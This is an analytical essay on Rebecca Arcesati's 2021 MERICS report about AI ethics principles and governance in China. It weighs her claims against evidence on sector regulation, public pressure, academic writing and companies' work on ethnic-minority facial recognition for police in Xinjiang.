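# "Lofty Principles, Conflicting Incentives": Rebecca Arcesati's 2021 MERICS report on AI ethics and governance in China

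## What the report is and what it argues

On 24 June 2021 the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, published a 20-page report by Rebecca Arcesati, then an analyst there, on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI) in China. Chinese ministries, companies and research institutes had by then issued many AI ethics principles, which are statements of values for developing and using AI, usually without legal force. AI surveillance had spread rapidly in the same years, including software for picking out members of ethnic minorities. Arcesati tries to explain how both could happen in one political system, and what European governments should do about it.

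The report is titled *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* on the MERICS website, but *Lofty Principles, Conflicting Interests* on the cover of the PDF. Readers may therefore mistake a citation of Arcesati (2021) under the second title for a different work. Both editions make the same argument. "Incentives" describes it better, because Arcesati uses the phrase "conflicting incentives" in the body of both editions, where she applies it to companies in particular.

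### The institute and its readers

Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set up MERICS in November 2013 and was its only funder until 2018. *Getting China right* (2023), MERICS's tenth-anniversary press release, lists companies, German ministries and the administrations of other EU countries among the sponsors of its projects. The institute has had a Brussels office since 2019 and says it advises the German parliament and government.

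Three months before the report came out, the Chinese Foreign Ministry imposed sanctions on ten Europeans and four European institutions, including MERICS. SWP's *Statement by European Research Institute Directors* (2021) describes this as retaliation for EU sanctions on Chinese officials over human rights abuses in Xinjiang, the north-western region home to the mostly Muslim Uighurs. MERICS (2021) rejected the allegations against it. The sanctions could have influenced the report, which discusses Xinjiang at some length, but they came late in the work. According to the endnotes, Arcesati consulted most of her online sources between September 2020 and January 2021.

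She wrote for European policymakers. In April 2021 the European Commission had proposed a law on AI that sorts systems by risk, and Arcesati thought Europe would have to work with other countries on standards and regulation. She takes up three questions:

- Who shapes AI ethics in China?
- How do regulators and companies handle ethical problems in healthcare, self-driving cars and public security? (In Chinese usage, public security means policing and the protection of social and political order.)
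- What does China's role in global AI governance mean for Europe?

### The 2017 AI plan and the bodies around it

Most of what Arcesati describes goes back to the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 AI plan), which the State Council, China's cabinet, released in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan set targets for ethics and law in three steps. By 2020 China was to have its first ethical norms, policies and regulations for AI in some areas. By 2025 it was to have an initial system of laws, ethical norms and policies, and be able to assess and control the security of AI systems. By 2030 the system was to be more comprehensive.

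These targets are part of a plan for growth. The State Council wanted a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020 and more than a trillion yuan by 2030. *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) puts the 2030 figure at about 150 billion dollars. Even the heading of the passage on ethics refers to norms "that promote the development of AI".

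The 2025 deadline has now passed. According to Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China*, a legal overview from around the end of that year, the foundations had largely taken shape through separate laws and rules rather than a single AI law. The State Council has also issued a national policy to speed up the adoption of AI from 2025 to 2035, translated in CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025).

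The State Council assigned an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology to carry out the 2017 AI plan. The ministry also convened a committee of experts, which drafted eight principles for responsible AI. The ministry issued these Governance Principles in 2019, and Arcesati calls them the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics up to then. The ministry also backs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that led the drafting of the earlier Beijing AI Principles.

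The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology works through its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which leads an alliance of technology companies and universities. The alliance produced a pledge of industry self-discipline. Other bodies, including the Chinese Electronics Standards Institute and the national information security committee TC260, develop technical standards.

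The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, appears in Arcesati's endnotes but not in her main text or list of abbreviations. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe it as marginal to AI policy until early 2020 and as the dominant AI regulator in the years that followed, with the science ministry clearly second. Arcesati was writing during that change. Her report describes fairly well which institutions mattered when officials and companies were writing principles, but it is less useful for identifying who would write the binding rules.

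### The four findings

Arcesati puts four key findings at the front of the report. In paraphrase:

1. Many actors shape AI ethics and governance in China, including central and local governments, private companies, academics and the public. The top leadership does not drive all of it, and regulation will emerge from the dealings of these groups with one another.
2. There has been notable progress in particular sectors, but a large gap remains between principles and practice, that is, between broad statements of values and the standards, laws and company procedures that would carry them out.
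3. Other countries have this gap too. It is especially pronounced in China because the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a core means of achieving its vision of government, which puts state control and political security above individual rights. Genuine concern for AI ethics exists alongside mass surveillance and ethnic profiling.
4. The EU needs to engage with Chinese actors, given China's progress in AI, its growing presence in standards bodies and the reach of its companies. It should treat official talk of ethics with great caution and push back against the use and export of AI for surveillance.

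### How the argument runs

Arcesati first describes a real conversation about AI ethics in China. Company executives sat on the science ministry's seven-member committee, scholars advised the government, and public anger over facial recognition and a face-swapping app pushed regulators to act. But the party-state (the Communist Party and the government it directs, treated as one political actor) sets strict limits on this conversation. Citizens and scholars could influence how shops and apps use facial data, but Arcesati gives no case in which they changed how the police use it.

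Arcesati argues that the limits fall there because of how the leadership ranks its values. It places national security and stability above privacy, transparency, accountability and individual rights, and sees them as both a condition and a result of economic growth. It also frames ethical questions about algorithms around the interests of the collective, which the party-state claims only it can legitimately represent. According to Arcesati, the leadership therefore sees no contradiction between wanting AI that does not harm the majority and approving its use against a minority that the party regards as a terrorist threat, a view she does not share.

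This reading is an interpretation of what leaders believe, and Arcesati draws it mainly from official texts, above all the 2017 AI plan. Parts of the plan strongly support it. In DigiChina's translation, the State Council looks forward to AI that can "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", and says that this will help to maintain social stability. It also calls for video analysis, biometric identification and "intelligent security and police products", in a passage that also covers food safety and earthquakes. The same plan has a chapter on laws and ethical norms, and nothing in the wording suggests that the drafters saw any tension between those norms and the security uses of AI.

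Another of Arcesati's readings is weaker. She suggests that the Chinese principles' references to harmony between humans and machines, together with the plan's call for "public opinion guidance", may show an intent to prepare society for more monitoring. The plan's passage on public opinion covers publicising progress in AI, winning public support for it and responding to the social and legal problems it may raise. This is propaganda work, but the passage does not mention monitoring. She makes the suggestion tentatively, and her argument does not depend on it.

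The ranking of values leads to lopsided data law. Rules on personal information were tightening in 2021, which Arcesati attributes partly to consumer anger. They put wide restrictions on companies while leaving the government, in her words, "nearly unrestrained power" to collect and use citizens' data for public security and law enforcement. She adds in an endnote that the Personal Information Protection Law, still a draft when she wrote, would also apply to state bodies, but that they could always invoke national security or the public interest. She expected these exceptions to leave the police's surveillance powers mostly intact, even though the law would formally cover them.

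Companies stand between these two regimes. They have reason to take ethics seriously, since a scandal can provoke regulators or customers. But they also depend on the government, which gives the industry generous policy support and is often one of its biggest clients. Arcesati calls these incentives conflicting because companies that profess AI ethics also have political, financial and reputational reasons to build surveillance products for the state, and little power to refuse it. She does not explain the reputational reasons, which presumably concern a company's standing with the officials who buy from it.

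Arcesati also remarks that many companies do not seem to find the use of AI in public security troubling at all, which fits poorly with an explanation based on conflicting incentives. These companies have no conflict to resolve, because they never meant their ethics policies to cover the police. The difference matters in practice. A company that sells surveillance tools against its better judgement might stop if the pressure eased or if other customers paid equally well, whereas a company that sees nothing wrong would first need a reason to stop. Arcesati leaves room for both kinds of company, and it is hard to tell them apart from their public statements.

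### Why this is not the charge that Chinese AI ethics is a sham

Arcesati grants that the Chinese government's rhetoric "can appear hypocritical", but her account of the leadership's values suggests that Chinese AI ethics is more than window dressing. If the leaders put stability first, and say so in their own plans, then surveillance in the name of stability follows from the values they profess. Those values can be sincere and still abhorrent, and Arcesati is blunt about the results, writing that the government "weaponizes AI against specific ethnic groups".

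Arcesati also judges different groups differently. She believes Chinese scholars sincerely want to make AI beneficial, and warns against treating all their research and foreign partnerships as the state's work. Companies are the only group whose ethics declarations she thinks may be a sham. She sees good faith in their research on ethics and safety, but is unsure whether their declarations change anything inside the company or are "ultimately empty commitments" that improve its image.

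Arcesati says twice that the gap between principles and practice also exists in other countries, and she adds that China is not alone in using or exporting AI for surveillance. She argues that China differs in the scale of the party-state's ambition to strengthen authoritarian rule with AI. That may well be right, but she does not measure the gap in any other country, so her claim that it is "particularly pronounced" in China is an inference from the party's aims and from what the state does with AI.

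### What Europe should do

Arcesati recommends that Europe engage with China on AI ethics because she thinks some of the concern behind China's principles is real. She suggests starting with AI's effect on sustainability and compatible safety frameworks for self-driving cars. She advises European officials to be open to concerns and solutions from Chinese lawmakers, academics and citizens. She says that when they deal with the government itself, they should assume that political interests will outweigh ethical ones and should not mistake similar wording for agreement. The Governance Principles resemble the EU's guidelines in several places, but she writes that the party-state's priority on political security is incompatible with an approach based on democracy, the rule of law and universal human rights.

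Arcesati's firmer proposals concern what Europe supplies. She wants robust ethical standards for AI research with Chinese partners. She also wants the EU to use its newly reformed export controls to keep European hardware, software and research out of unethical applications, in China and elsewhere, and to work with other democracies on standards that reflect liberal values. She covers all this in only a few paragraphs and skips the awkward cases, such as whether a European university should work on, say, privacy techniques with a company that sits on an ethics committee and also sells to the police.

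The last recommendation is to keep pressing Beijing on commitments it has already made. China had stayed out of the OECD's AI principles and the Global Partnership on AI, a coalition that the G7 countries started. But in June 2019, as a G20 member, it signed that group's AI principles, which draw on the OECD's text. The G20 principles are not binding, and Arcesati notes that it was unclear whether any concrete action would follow. European governments can still hold China to them without first persuading it to sign anything new.

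## Evidence from principles, sector rules and academic writing

Arcesati worked from documents and reports no interviews of her own. Her 69 endnotes cite government plans and technical standards, white papers from state think tanks, company codes of ethics, Chinese and foreign press reports, and earlier research in English. She also reviewed Chinese academic papers in China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the largest database of Chinese academic journals.

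Documents like these are good evidence of who drafted a text, which values the drafters named and when a regulator acted, but poor evidence of what people did in practice. An outsider cannot tell from a company's published ethics code whether any engineer ever dropped a feature because of it. Arcesati's method therefore supports her claim that many groups helped shape Chinese AI ethics better than it supports her claim about the gap between principles and practice. She can show that there were few binding rules, but not that the principles had no effect.

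### The three texts of 2019

Three sets of AI ethics principles came out in just over three weeks in 2019. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released one of them, the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, on 25 May. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was the lead drafter. The 15 principles cover research, use and governance. According to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), the Beijing academy issued them jointly with Peking and Tsinghua universities, two state research institutes and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

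The alliance of companies and universities under the industry ministry's think tank then released the Joint Pledge on industry self-discipline on 31 May. Signatories would test their algorithms for discrimination by race, gender, nationality, age or religious belief, and carry out ethics reviews, in which a committee can approve, change or reject a project. New America's *Translation* (2019) is of a draft that was open for comment until the end of June, and according to its introduction, it was unclear whether all the alliance's members would sign a final version. Arcesati cites this draft but describes the pledge as an industry commitment, which slightly overstates its status.

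The science ministry's expert committee published the Governance Principles on 17 June. New America lists the committee's seven members: the chairman Xue Lan of Tsinghua, Li Renhan of Shanghai University, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law, Zeng Yi again, Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com, and Yin Qi of the facial recognition company Megvii. The list supports Arcesati's point that officials did not write these texts alone. The committee is also small and includes nobody from a consumer group.

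The eight principles, in summary from DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), are:

1. Harmony and friendliness: AI should serve humanity's common well-being and promote "human-machine harmony", on the premise of "safeguarding societal security and respecting human rights".
2. Fairness and justice: developers should eliminate bias and discrimination from data, algorithms and products.
3. Inclusivity and sharing: AI should be environmentally friendly, narrow regional gaps and avoid data monopolies.
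4. Respect for privacy: there should be limits on the use of personal information, and ways for people to withdraw their permission.
5. Safety and controllability: systems should become steadily more transparent, explainable and reliable.
6. Shared responsibility: developers, users and beneficiaries should each have clear duties.
7. Open collaboration: countries should seek consensus on governing AI, with "full respect for each country's principles and practices".
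8. Agile governance: regulators should look for risks and resolve them while promoting innovation.

Arcesati finds an "applied approach" in all these discussions. She cites *China's Approach to AI Ethics*, a 2020 essay for the innovation foundation Nesta in which Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the UN, praised the Beijing principles as detailed and action-oriented. In 2019, the news site TechNode found more substance in them than in the OECD's principles, but no concrete steps for carrying them out. TechNode's judgement fits the text better, because the Beijing principle on implementation mainly encourages people in each field to write more specific guidelines later.

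### Rival readings of the same words

Arcesati warns against taking the Governance Principles at face value. She writes that their reference to "human rights" does not imply support for liberal democratic values. In her reading, the term "societal security" reflects the party's view that stability and collective well-being rank above individual freedoms.

The committee listed societal security and human rights together as premises without ranking them, so readers have to infer any ranking from what the party has said and done elsewhere. Sheehan (2024) points out in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. "Societal security" might therefore mean little more than public safety. Arcesati's reading is still plausible, because the party-state would decide in practice what the phrase required.

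"Harmony" is more doubtful. Arcesati treats it as part of a political project to keep the regime stable, although she also describes Zeng's use of it as a concept from Chinese philosophy. Gal follows Zeng's own explanation, in which all forms of life evolve in harmony rather than in competition. In an interview quoted in Zhu's *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* (2022), Zeng called human-centred principles short-sighted, partly because future AI systems might become conscious or become moral agents, a concern unrelated to policing. But Zeng could not control how officials used the word, and foreign governments were wary of it. According to Zhu, Zeng proposed "harmonious symbiosis" as a core value for UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, but some representatives would not accept the terms "harmony" and "a community with a shared future for mankind". The final text uses "living in peaceful,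 just and interconnected societies" instead.

Gal concluded that China's approach to AI ethics had more similarities with other countries' approaches than differences, and named harmony as the exception. In an endnote, Arcesati lists many of the same overlaps with the EU's guidelines, including privacy, fairness, sustainability and explainability, but adds that similar terms do not imply the same meaning.

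Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, base their whole comparison of the Governance Principles and the EU guidelines on that caution. They argue that the Chinese principles set goals to strive for, in a Confucian tradition of virtuous government, while the European ones forbid particular harms, in an Enlightenment tradition of individual rights. Their clearest example is privacy, which in Europe protects people from both companies and the state, but in China protects them only from companies, and the state keeps full access to their data. Arcesati says much the same about Chinese data law, but she attributes this to the party's priorities, while Fung and Etienne attribute it to citizens' trust in their government. They conclude that the two sets of guidelines are complementary and should be adopted together.

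Their cultural explanation fits poorly with some of their own evidence. They describe Japan as having a similar Buddhist and Confucian heritage, yet report that the Japanese have little trust in their government. Some of the contrast in wording also depends on the translation. They quote the Chinese principle on fairness as asking developers to eliminate prejudice "as much as possible", but DigiChina's version lacks that qualification. They also treat naming vulnerable groups as typical of the European text, although the Joint Pledge names several.

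Roberts and colleagues also expected culture to matter, with more weight on community and less on individual rights, but they attribute the difference in privacy protection to institutions. European law has vague public-interest exceptions too, but European courts can review how governments use them, while Chinese courts answer to the legislature and in effect to the party. This is the most useful of the explanations because it shows why similar wording gives people different protection, without relying on guesses about what leaders or citizens believe. It also supports Arcesati's practical advice to Europe. Her emphasis on security, however, is only one way to describe the whole strategy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) characterises China's approach by its focus on innovation and, more recently, "common prosperity".

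### Healthcare and self-driving cars

If the party's security priorities widen the gap between principles and practice, the gap should be narrower where AI has little to do with political control. It does look narrower in Arcesati's studies of healthcare and self-driving cars, though these allow only a rough check.

In healthcare, regulators mostly extended their existing procedures for medical equipment. They issued criteria for assessing devices that use deep learning, and set up evaluation and certification for medical products that use big data. Arcesati counts about a dozen policies, standards and sets of criteria, and judges healthcare to be ahead of other sectors. The authorities concentrated on safety and data security, which made sense because healthcare accounted for about 60 percent of the data breaches reported in China in 2017 and 2018.

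This left out algorithmic bias, meaning results that are systematically worse for one social group because the training data are flawed or unrepresentative. A diagnostic tool could pass a security assessment and still work badly for patients from groups that were rare in its training data. Ethics review was also incomplete, because most developers of medical AI were technology firms and so outside the remit of the health system's ethics committees. In several provinces and cities, the committees also lacked technical expertise in AI.

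Consent was another weak point. Roberts and colleagues describe how WeDoctor, a Tencent-backed company, offered free check-ups to rural residents under agreements with local governments. The results went automatically to WeDoctor's cloud without the patients' consent, and the company trained its AI products on them. They interpret this as a preference for public health over individual autonomy, in a country with about 1.8 doctors per thousand people, compared with an OECD average of 3.4. Arcesati cites them on this point. The case supports her view that Chinese policy puts the collective first, but political security does not explain this case.

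For self-driving cars, local authorities had been setting standards for road tests since 2017, and national testing rules followed. Regulators planned a basic system of standards by 2025. Companies did much of the work:

- Baidu was one of 11 international companies behind a white paper on applying the car industry's existing safety standards to automated driving.
- A Baidu laboratory led the effort behind China's first technical specification for the information security of connected vehicles, which covers data, networks and hardware.
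- Another Baidu laboratory studied adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a deep-learning model.

Arcesati connects the attention to safety with a few fatal accidents in China and abroad that caused wide public discussion. She notes that the state planning agency lowered its market-share targets for autonomous vehicles in February 2020, and takes this as a sign that safety had become a higher priority. The lower targets could equally mean that the technology was behind schedule. Her account is almost entirely about safety and information security, and she does not discuss who is liable after a crash or whether the police can use the data that the cars collect.

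Arcesati gives no general explanation for why rules advanced further in these fields, but her details suggest several reasons. Regulators already had ways of approving medical devices and testing vehicles, and could add requirements for AI without first resolving disagreements about values. Carmakers needed rules before they could put automated cars on public roads. The state also had nothing to gain from unsafe cars or faulty scanners. Arcesati reports no inspections or accident rates, so this evidence doesn't show how well companies complied.

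### How much the public changed

The best-known case of public pressure in Arcesati's report is that of Guo Bing, a law professor who bought an annual pass to a Hangzhou wildlife park in 2019. Six months later, the park told passholders they would have to enter by face scan, and he sued. Arcesati writes that he won, which is true in a narrow sense. According to Sixth Tone's *A Professor, a Zoo, and the Future of Facial Recognition in China*, the court ordered the park to delete his facial data and pay him just over 1,000 yuan. In April 2021, an appeal court upheld the verdict and ordered the park to delete his fingerprint data too.

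Guo had wanted a ruling against compulsory face scans. Shen (2021) reported in *China's first facial-recognition lawsuit comes to an end with new ruling* that the appeal court did not examine whether the park could keep refusing entry to customers who withheld their facial data. Guo said a verdict limited to deleting his data was "basically a waste of paper".

The case had more effect outside the courtroom. Fortune (2020) reported that the park later offered fingerprint entry as an alternative, and that Hangzhou was considering what would be China's first ban on mandatory facial recognition for private citizens. Sixth Tone credits Guo with encouraging others, especially lawyers, to speak out, but also notes that the new restrictions rarely applied to the public security apparatus.

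The face-swapping app ZAO is a stronger case, though regulation did not begin with it. Users were angry about privacy and copyright within days of its release in August 2019. Regulators told its parent company to take corrective action, and in November they issued rules that required labels on audio and video made with deep learning and banned using the technology for fake news. Arcesati says the rules were "apparently" a reaction to ZAO. Sheehan agrees that they were probably a hasty response to the outcry.

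But Sheehan also traces official concern back to February 2019, when a user's video with one actress's face swapped for another's went viral. By April lawmakers had announced amendments to the Civil Code to ban such violations of a person's likeness. The video had also caused a public row, so the earlier date rules out ZAO as the starting point but not public influence in general. Sheehan's wider conclusion is that the party's concern about online content usually started the process, and that journalists, scholars, companies and citizens then changed what the rules covered. This supports a limited form of Arcesati's claim of influence, in which the public could hasten or reshape rules that officials already had their own reasons to want.

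She also cites a 2019 survey of 6,152 people by a research centre affiliated with the newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily*, in which over 70 percent were worried about privacy and facial recognition. Sixth Tone's *User Concerns Over Facial Recognition High, China Survey Says* reports that 80 percent worried about leaks of their personal information and 83 percent wanted a way to see or delete their facial data. Arcesati leaves out that between 60 and 70 percent also agreed that the technology was convenient and ensured safety. The survey is good evidence against the idea that Chinese people do not care about privacy. It is weaker evidence of opposition to police surveillance, because the questions covered places such as stations, schools, housing complexes and shopping malls, and many of the worries were about fraud and stolen data.

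### What Chinese scholars wrote

Arcesati based her account of academic opinion on her review of CNKI papers published since 2017. She does not give her search terms or the number of papers. She concluded that most of the papers were limited to concepts and proposals for norms and regulation, and that critical research on specific applications was mostly missing, with notable exceptions.

Zhu later reviewed Chinese academic writing on AI ethics more systematically. Zhu searched leading social science journals in CNKI for "AI ethics" from 2011 to 2020 and found 328 articles, 289 of them from 2020. After removing irrelevant articles, Zhu coded the remaining 262 line by line for the problems, real cases, solutions and guidelines they discussed. The results don't describe Chinese academia as a whole, because the search will have missed papers that used the word "governance" instead, and Zhu left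 out the channels where technology companies publish work by invited scholars.

Privacy was the most common concern, raised in 99 articles, ahead of equality (95) and threats to human agency (88). Under equality, scholars wrote mostly about online shops charging customers different prices, unequal access to technology and the power of large companies. They mentioned racist or sexist AI in passing but rarely analysed it. Arcesati found that medical regulation did not address this kind of bias, and these journals contained little about it either.

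Zhu's figures support Arcesati's view that Chinese scholars had real ethical concerns, many of them shared with scholars abroad, and give a more precise picture of what the scholars wanted. Among the 166 articles that offered solutions, the most common proposal was structural reform, which included ethics committees, audits of algorithms and penalties for misuse. It appeared in 73 articles, while 69 proposed legislation and 52 proposed ethical principles. Many scholars evidently thought, as Arcesati did, that principles were not enough. Zhu leaves open whether stricter rules came from such calls or from the government's tightening control of technology companies. Zhu cites Arcesati for the claim that scholars' influence was growing, so the article is not independent support for it.

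Most of the real cases in the articles were foreign. Google appeared as an example of unethical AI in 41 articles, Facebook in 32 and Microsoft in 21. ByteDance, the most cited Chinese company, appeared in eight, and Baidu in five. The articles contained very little on the government's own facial recognition systems. Zhu suggests that scholars may have avoided domestic scandals to stay out of controversy, or that journals may have filtered out such papers, but leaves the question open. Fame explains some of the imbalance, since the most cited single case was AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program. It does not explain why scholars who worried so much about privacy wrote so little about police cameras. Arcesati's account of a debate within strict political limits fits this evidence well.

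## Evidence from company conduct and surveillance contracts

Arcesati argues that companies act against their professed ethics in police surveillance, so this is where she most needs evidence. Chinese scholars wrote very little about it. She examines one company in detail and several others briefly, and explains in general terms why companies act this way.

### How the incentives work

The government is an AI company's patron, regulator and customer, so a company that turned down police work would risk more than that contract, because the officials it disappointed might also have a say in its subsidies or its next bid. A company that takes the work gains revenue, political goodwill and a reputation as a reliable supplier. There is less pressure to refuse. Customers and regulators can punish a company for misusing shoppers' data, but Arcesati gives no example of anyone in China punishing a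 company for what it sold to the police.

The government also left much of the ethical supervision to companies. In 2020 the industry ministry's think tank named companies as the main bodies for governing AI in the near term. In 2018 the same think tank had recommended more vigorous use of AI in public security, including for censorship and monitoring public opinion.

Police buyers can even require face recognition that identifies Uyghurs. Healy (2021), in an expert report for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, explains that national standards determine the requirements in public tenders. In December 2017 IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, found a draft standard from the Ministry of Public Security that called for face recognition systems to classify faces as "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur". The ministry never published the draft, but Healy argues that the published standards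 tacitly require this feature and that tenders routinely specify it.

A company that wants such a contract has to build the feature, but it can choose not to bid. Arcesati writes that companies have limited ability to push back, yet she cites no company that refused police work and suffered for it. Her evidence that the state rewards suppliers is much stronger than her evidence that it compels them.

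The companies also had their own ethics codes, which weighed against these rewards. Baidu and Tencent published theirs in 2018. Tencent's was the most detailed and called for AI that is available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Arcesati found that few companies had turned such commitments into procedures, which can be slow and expensive. Megvii was one of the few, so it's a fairer test than a company with only a list of values.

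### Megvii from 2017 to 2021

Megvii makes facial recognition software under the name Face++. Arcesati presents a timeline of the company's work on AI ethics alongside its "human rights entanglements".

The earliest entry is from 2017, when Megvii became a "technical support unit" of a police video laboratory in Xinjiang. According to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *East Turkestan Transformed Into the Testing Ground for the Security State*, the regional police and another agency had set up the laboratory so that officers could test video analysis for maintaining stability. Megvii had exhibited at a security fair in Urumqi, the regional capital, that August. In *ChinAI Newsletter #11*, Ding wrote that Megvii had "apparently" become a support unit, and that it is hard to tell what happens at such fairs. Megvii's status as a support unit is good evidence that it wanted police customers in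 Xinjiang, but it doesn't show what the company delivered.

In April 2019 the *New York Times* named Megvii among several companies involved in software for recognising Uighurs. On 2 May, Human Rights Watch made a more serious accusation in *China’s Algorithms of Repression*. The group had obtained an app that police in Xinjiang used to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that collects data on residents and flags people for investigation. People could be flagged for using a phone registered to someone else or an "unusual" amount of electricity. A Berlin security company reverse-engineered the app and found code from Face++. Human Rights Watch at first said the app used this code to match faces with identity photos.

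This was wrong. The day before publication, Megvii had denied any relationship with the platform, and later in May it told Human Rights Watch that its access logs showed no active use of the account. Human Rights Watch then confirmed that the Face++ code, which was part of the log-in function, did not work. It corrected the report, wrote that Face++ "seems not to have collaborated" in the version it had examined, and decided not to highlight the name in its recommendations. It stood by the report's main points, according to BloombergQuint's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police*.

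Arcesati mentions the clarification but still counts the episode among Megvii's entanglements. After the correction, it is barely evidence against Megvii. Subsidiaries of a state-owned military contractor supplied the platform and developed the app. Much of the system seemed to run on simple if-then rules, so one of the best-documented tools of repression in Xinjiang may have relied little on advanced AI.

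Megvii's chief executive, Yin Qi, sat on the committee that drafted the Governance Principles. He defended the company that year in an interview with the South China Morning Post, *Rising Chinese AI star Megvii gets caught in the US-China tech war*. Asked about Xinjiang, he said that "technology is definitely not to blame" and that someone should be responsible, but he did not say who.

In July 2019 Megvii published six AI principles, a code of conduct for employees and a protocol for customers on the correct use of its products. It also announced an ethics committee of executives and outside experts, which would make recommendations to the board after internal investigations and whistleblower reports. In the same month the company argued that it could not prevent third parties from misusing its technology. That argument is hard to reconcile with the protocol it had just issued, unless the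 protocol was only advice.

Megvii was also trying to go public in 2019, and its prospectus named the members of its ethics committee. One was Emmanuel Lagarrigue, chief innovation officer of the French company Schneider Electric. He told IPVM, for *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), that Megvii had approached him in mid-2019 and that he had declined later that year, "before that committee was ever assembled". If he remembered correctly, Megvii presented the committee to investors before it was operating. The company may have expected him to accept, so the listing was not necessarily a deliberate lie. But the episode is a good reason to doubt that the committee was important, and Arcesati could not establish that it had changed anything.

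On 9 October 2019 the US Commerce Department put Megvii on its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to send it American technology. According to SpyLedger, a database of surveillance companies, Megvii was one of 28 Chinese entities the department added over abuses against Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Megvii continued its ethics work, founding an AI governance research institute in January 2020. In July Yin gave a speech on privacy and ethical use at Shanghai's World AI Conference.

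The most damaging document came out that December. IPVM had found a confidential report on Huawei's website about a joint test of Megvii's face recognition software on Huawei's video equipment. The report listed "Uyghur alert" among the basic functions that the software had passed, and the software could also classify faces by ethnicity. Huawei deleted the file after IPVM asked about it, and said the work was "simply a test" with no real-world application. Megvii said its products were not designed or customised to target or label ethnic groups, but would not discuss the document on the record. China's Foreign Ministry called the story slander.

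Neither company claimed that the document was a forgery, and it flatly contradicts Megvii's general denial. It is dated 8 January 2018, and the test took place 18 months before Megvii adopted its principles. Arcesati's timeline puts the discovery at the end, after the principles, the committee and the speech, so readers could easily conclude that Megvii was building Uighur alarms while professing AI ethics. The test proves that Megvii had built the feature, but not that it kept the feature afterwards, and a company could in theory have adopted principles because it regretted such work. However, nothing in Megvii's replies suggests regret, and the company did not say that it had once offered the function and then withdrawn it.

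### Other companies, and who found the evidence

Arcesati shows that Megvii was not the only case. Press reports linked Yitu, SenseTime and CloudWalk to minority-recognition software. IPVM reported that Alibaba had developed software that could pick out Uighurs in images and videos. When IPVM asked Uniview, China's third-largest maker of surveillance cameras, about its software for tracking Uighurs, the company said it pursued "tech for social good" through an ethics code and an ethics panel.

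Uniview's answer is the best support for Arcesati's remark that many companies don't find police work troubling, though it could also be a press officer's stock reply. IPVM could document the feature, but not what Uniview's managers thought about it.

The largest sums went to Hikvision and Dahua, which won bids worth over a billion dollars for surveillance projects in Xinjiang between 2016 and 2018. According to IPVM, the tender for one Hikvision project in Moyu County required facial recognition cameras at the entrances of 967 mosques and panoramic cameras for a re-education camp. In its social responsibility report, Hikvision wrote that it had advised users to "prudently consider reasonable necessity".

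These contracts were lucrative, but Hikvision is a poor example of conflicting incentives. Arcesati applies the phrase to private companies, while Setiwaldi (2023), in *Surveillance Tech Series*, describes Hikvision as founded and controlled by the state. The state did not have to tempt such a company to abandon its principles. China Telecom is a poor example for the same reason. It is a state-owned carrier and the subject of a case study in C4ADS's *Hardwired Repression* (2026), a report on surveillance in the Uighur region.

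American companies are a more useful comparison, since they depend far less on the party's favour. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) described American technology as the foundation of China's surveillance system. The system that Huawei and Megvii tested ran on Nvidia chips, though IPVM did not know whether Nvidia was aware of this. Human Rights Watch reported that the American company Thermo Fisher supplied DNA sequencers to police in Xinjiang. Money was apparently enough to motivate some American suppliers without any political pressure, and it may have been enough for some Chinese ones too.

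Much of this evidence comes from a single source, IPVM. Arcesati cites at least six of its articles, including those behind her claims about Alibaba, Uniview, the Xinjiang contracts and Megvii's ethics committee. The Atlantic's *The Tech Site That Took On China's Surveillance State* (2023) describes IPVM as a niche outlet for surveillance professionals that later produced a string of scoops, often with major newspapers. IPVM openly takes sides and warns its readers about doing business with these companies. But it also reproduces its source documents and prints the companies' replies, so readers can check most of its factual claims.

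Other reporters found similar material. Huawei said in December 2020 that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. That month, *Huawei built multiple products touted as capable of identifying ethnicity, documents show* (2020), a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, described marketing documents for several products that Huawei had developed with security contractors. Some of the documents advertised the ability to identify people by ethnic group.

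All these cases came to light because journalists and rights groups went looking for abuses. They establish that minority recognition was a normal product among the leading camera and facial recognition companies, but they can't show what share of Chinese AI companies sold to the police or how many of those had ethics codes.

### What the contracts show

Procurement records are a better guide to how widespread the incentives were. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied the market for facial recognition, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, summarises their research in *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China*. They began with almost 3 million public contracts from 2013 to 2019 in a Ministry of Finance database. Over 28,000 of these, about 1%, involved at least one AI company, and 1,095 AI companies had won a contract. These figures confirm that the state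 was a customer for a large part of the industry, but they don't count surveillance suppliers, because not all the contracts were for security.

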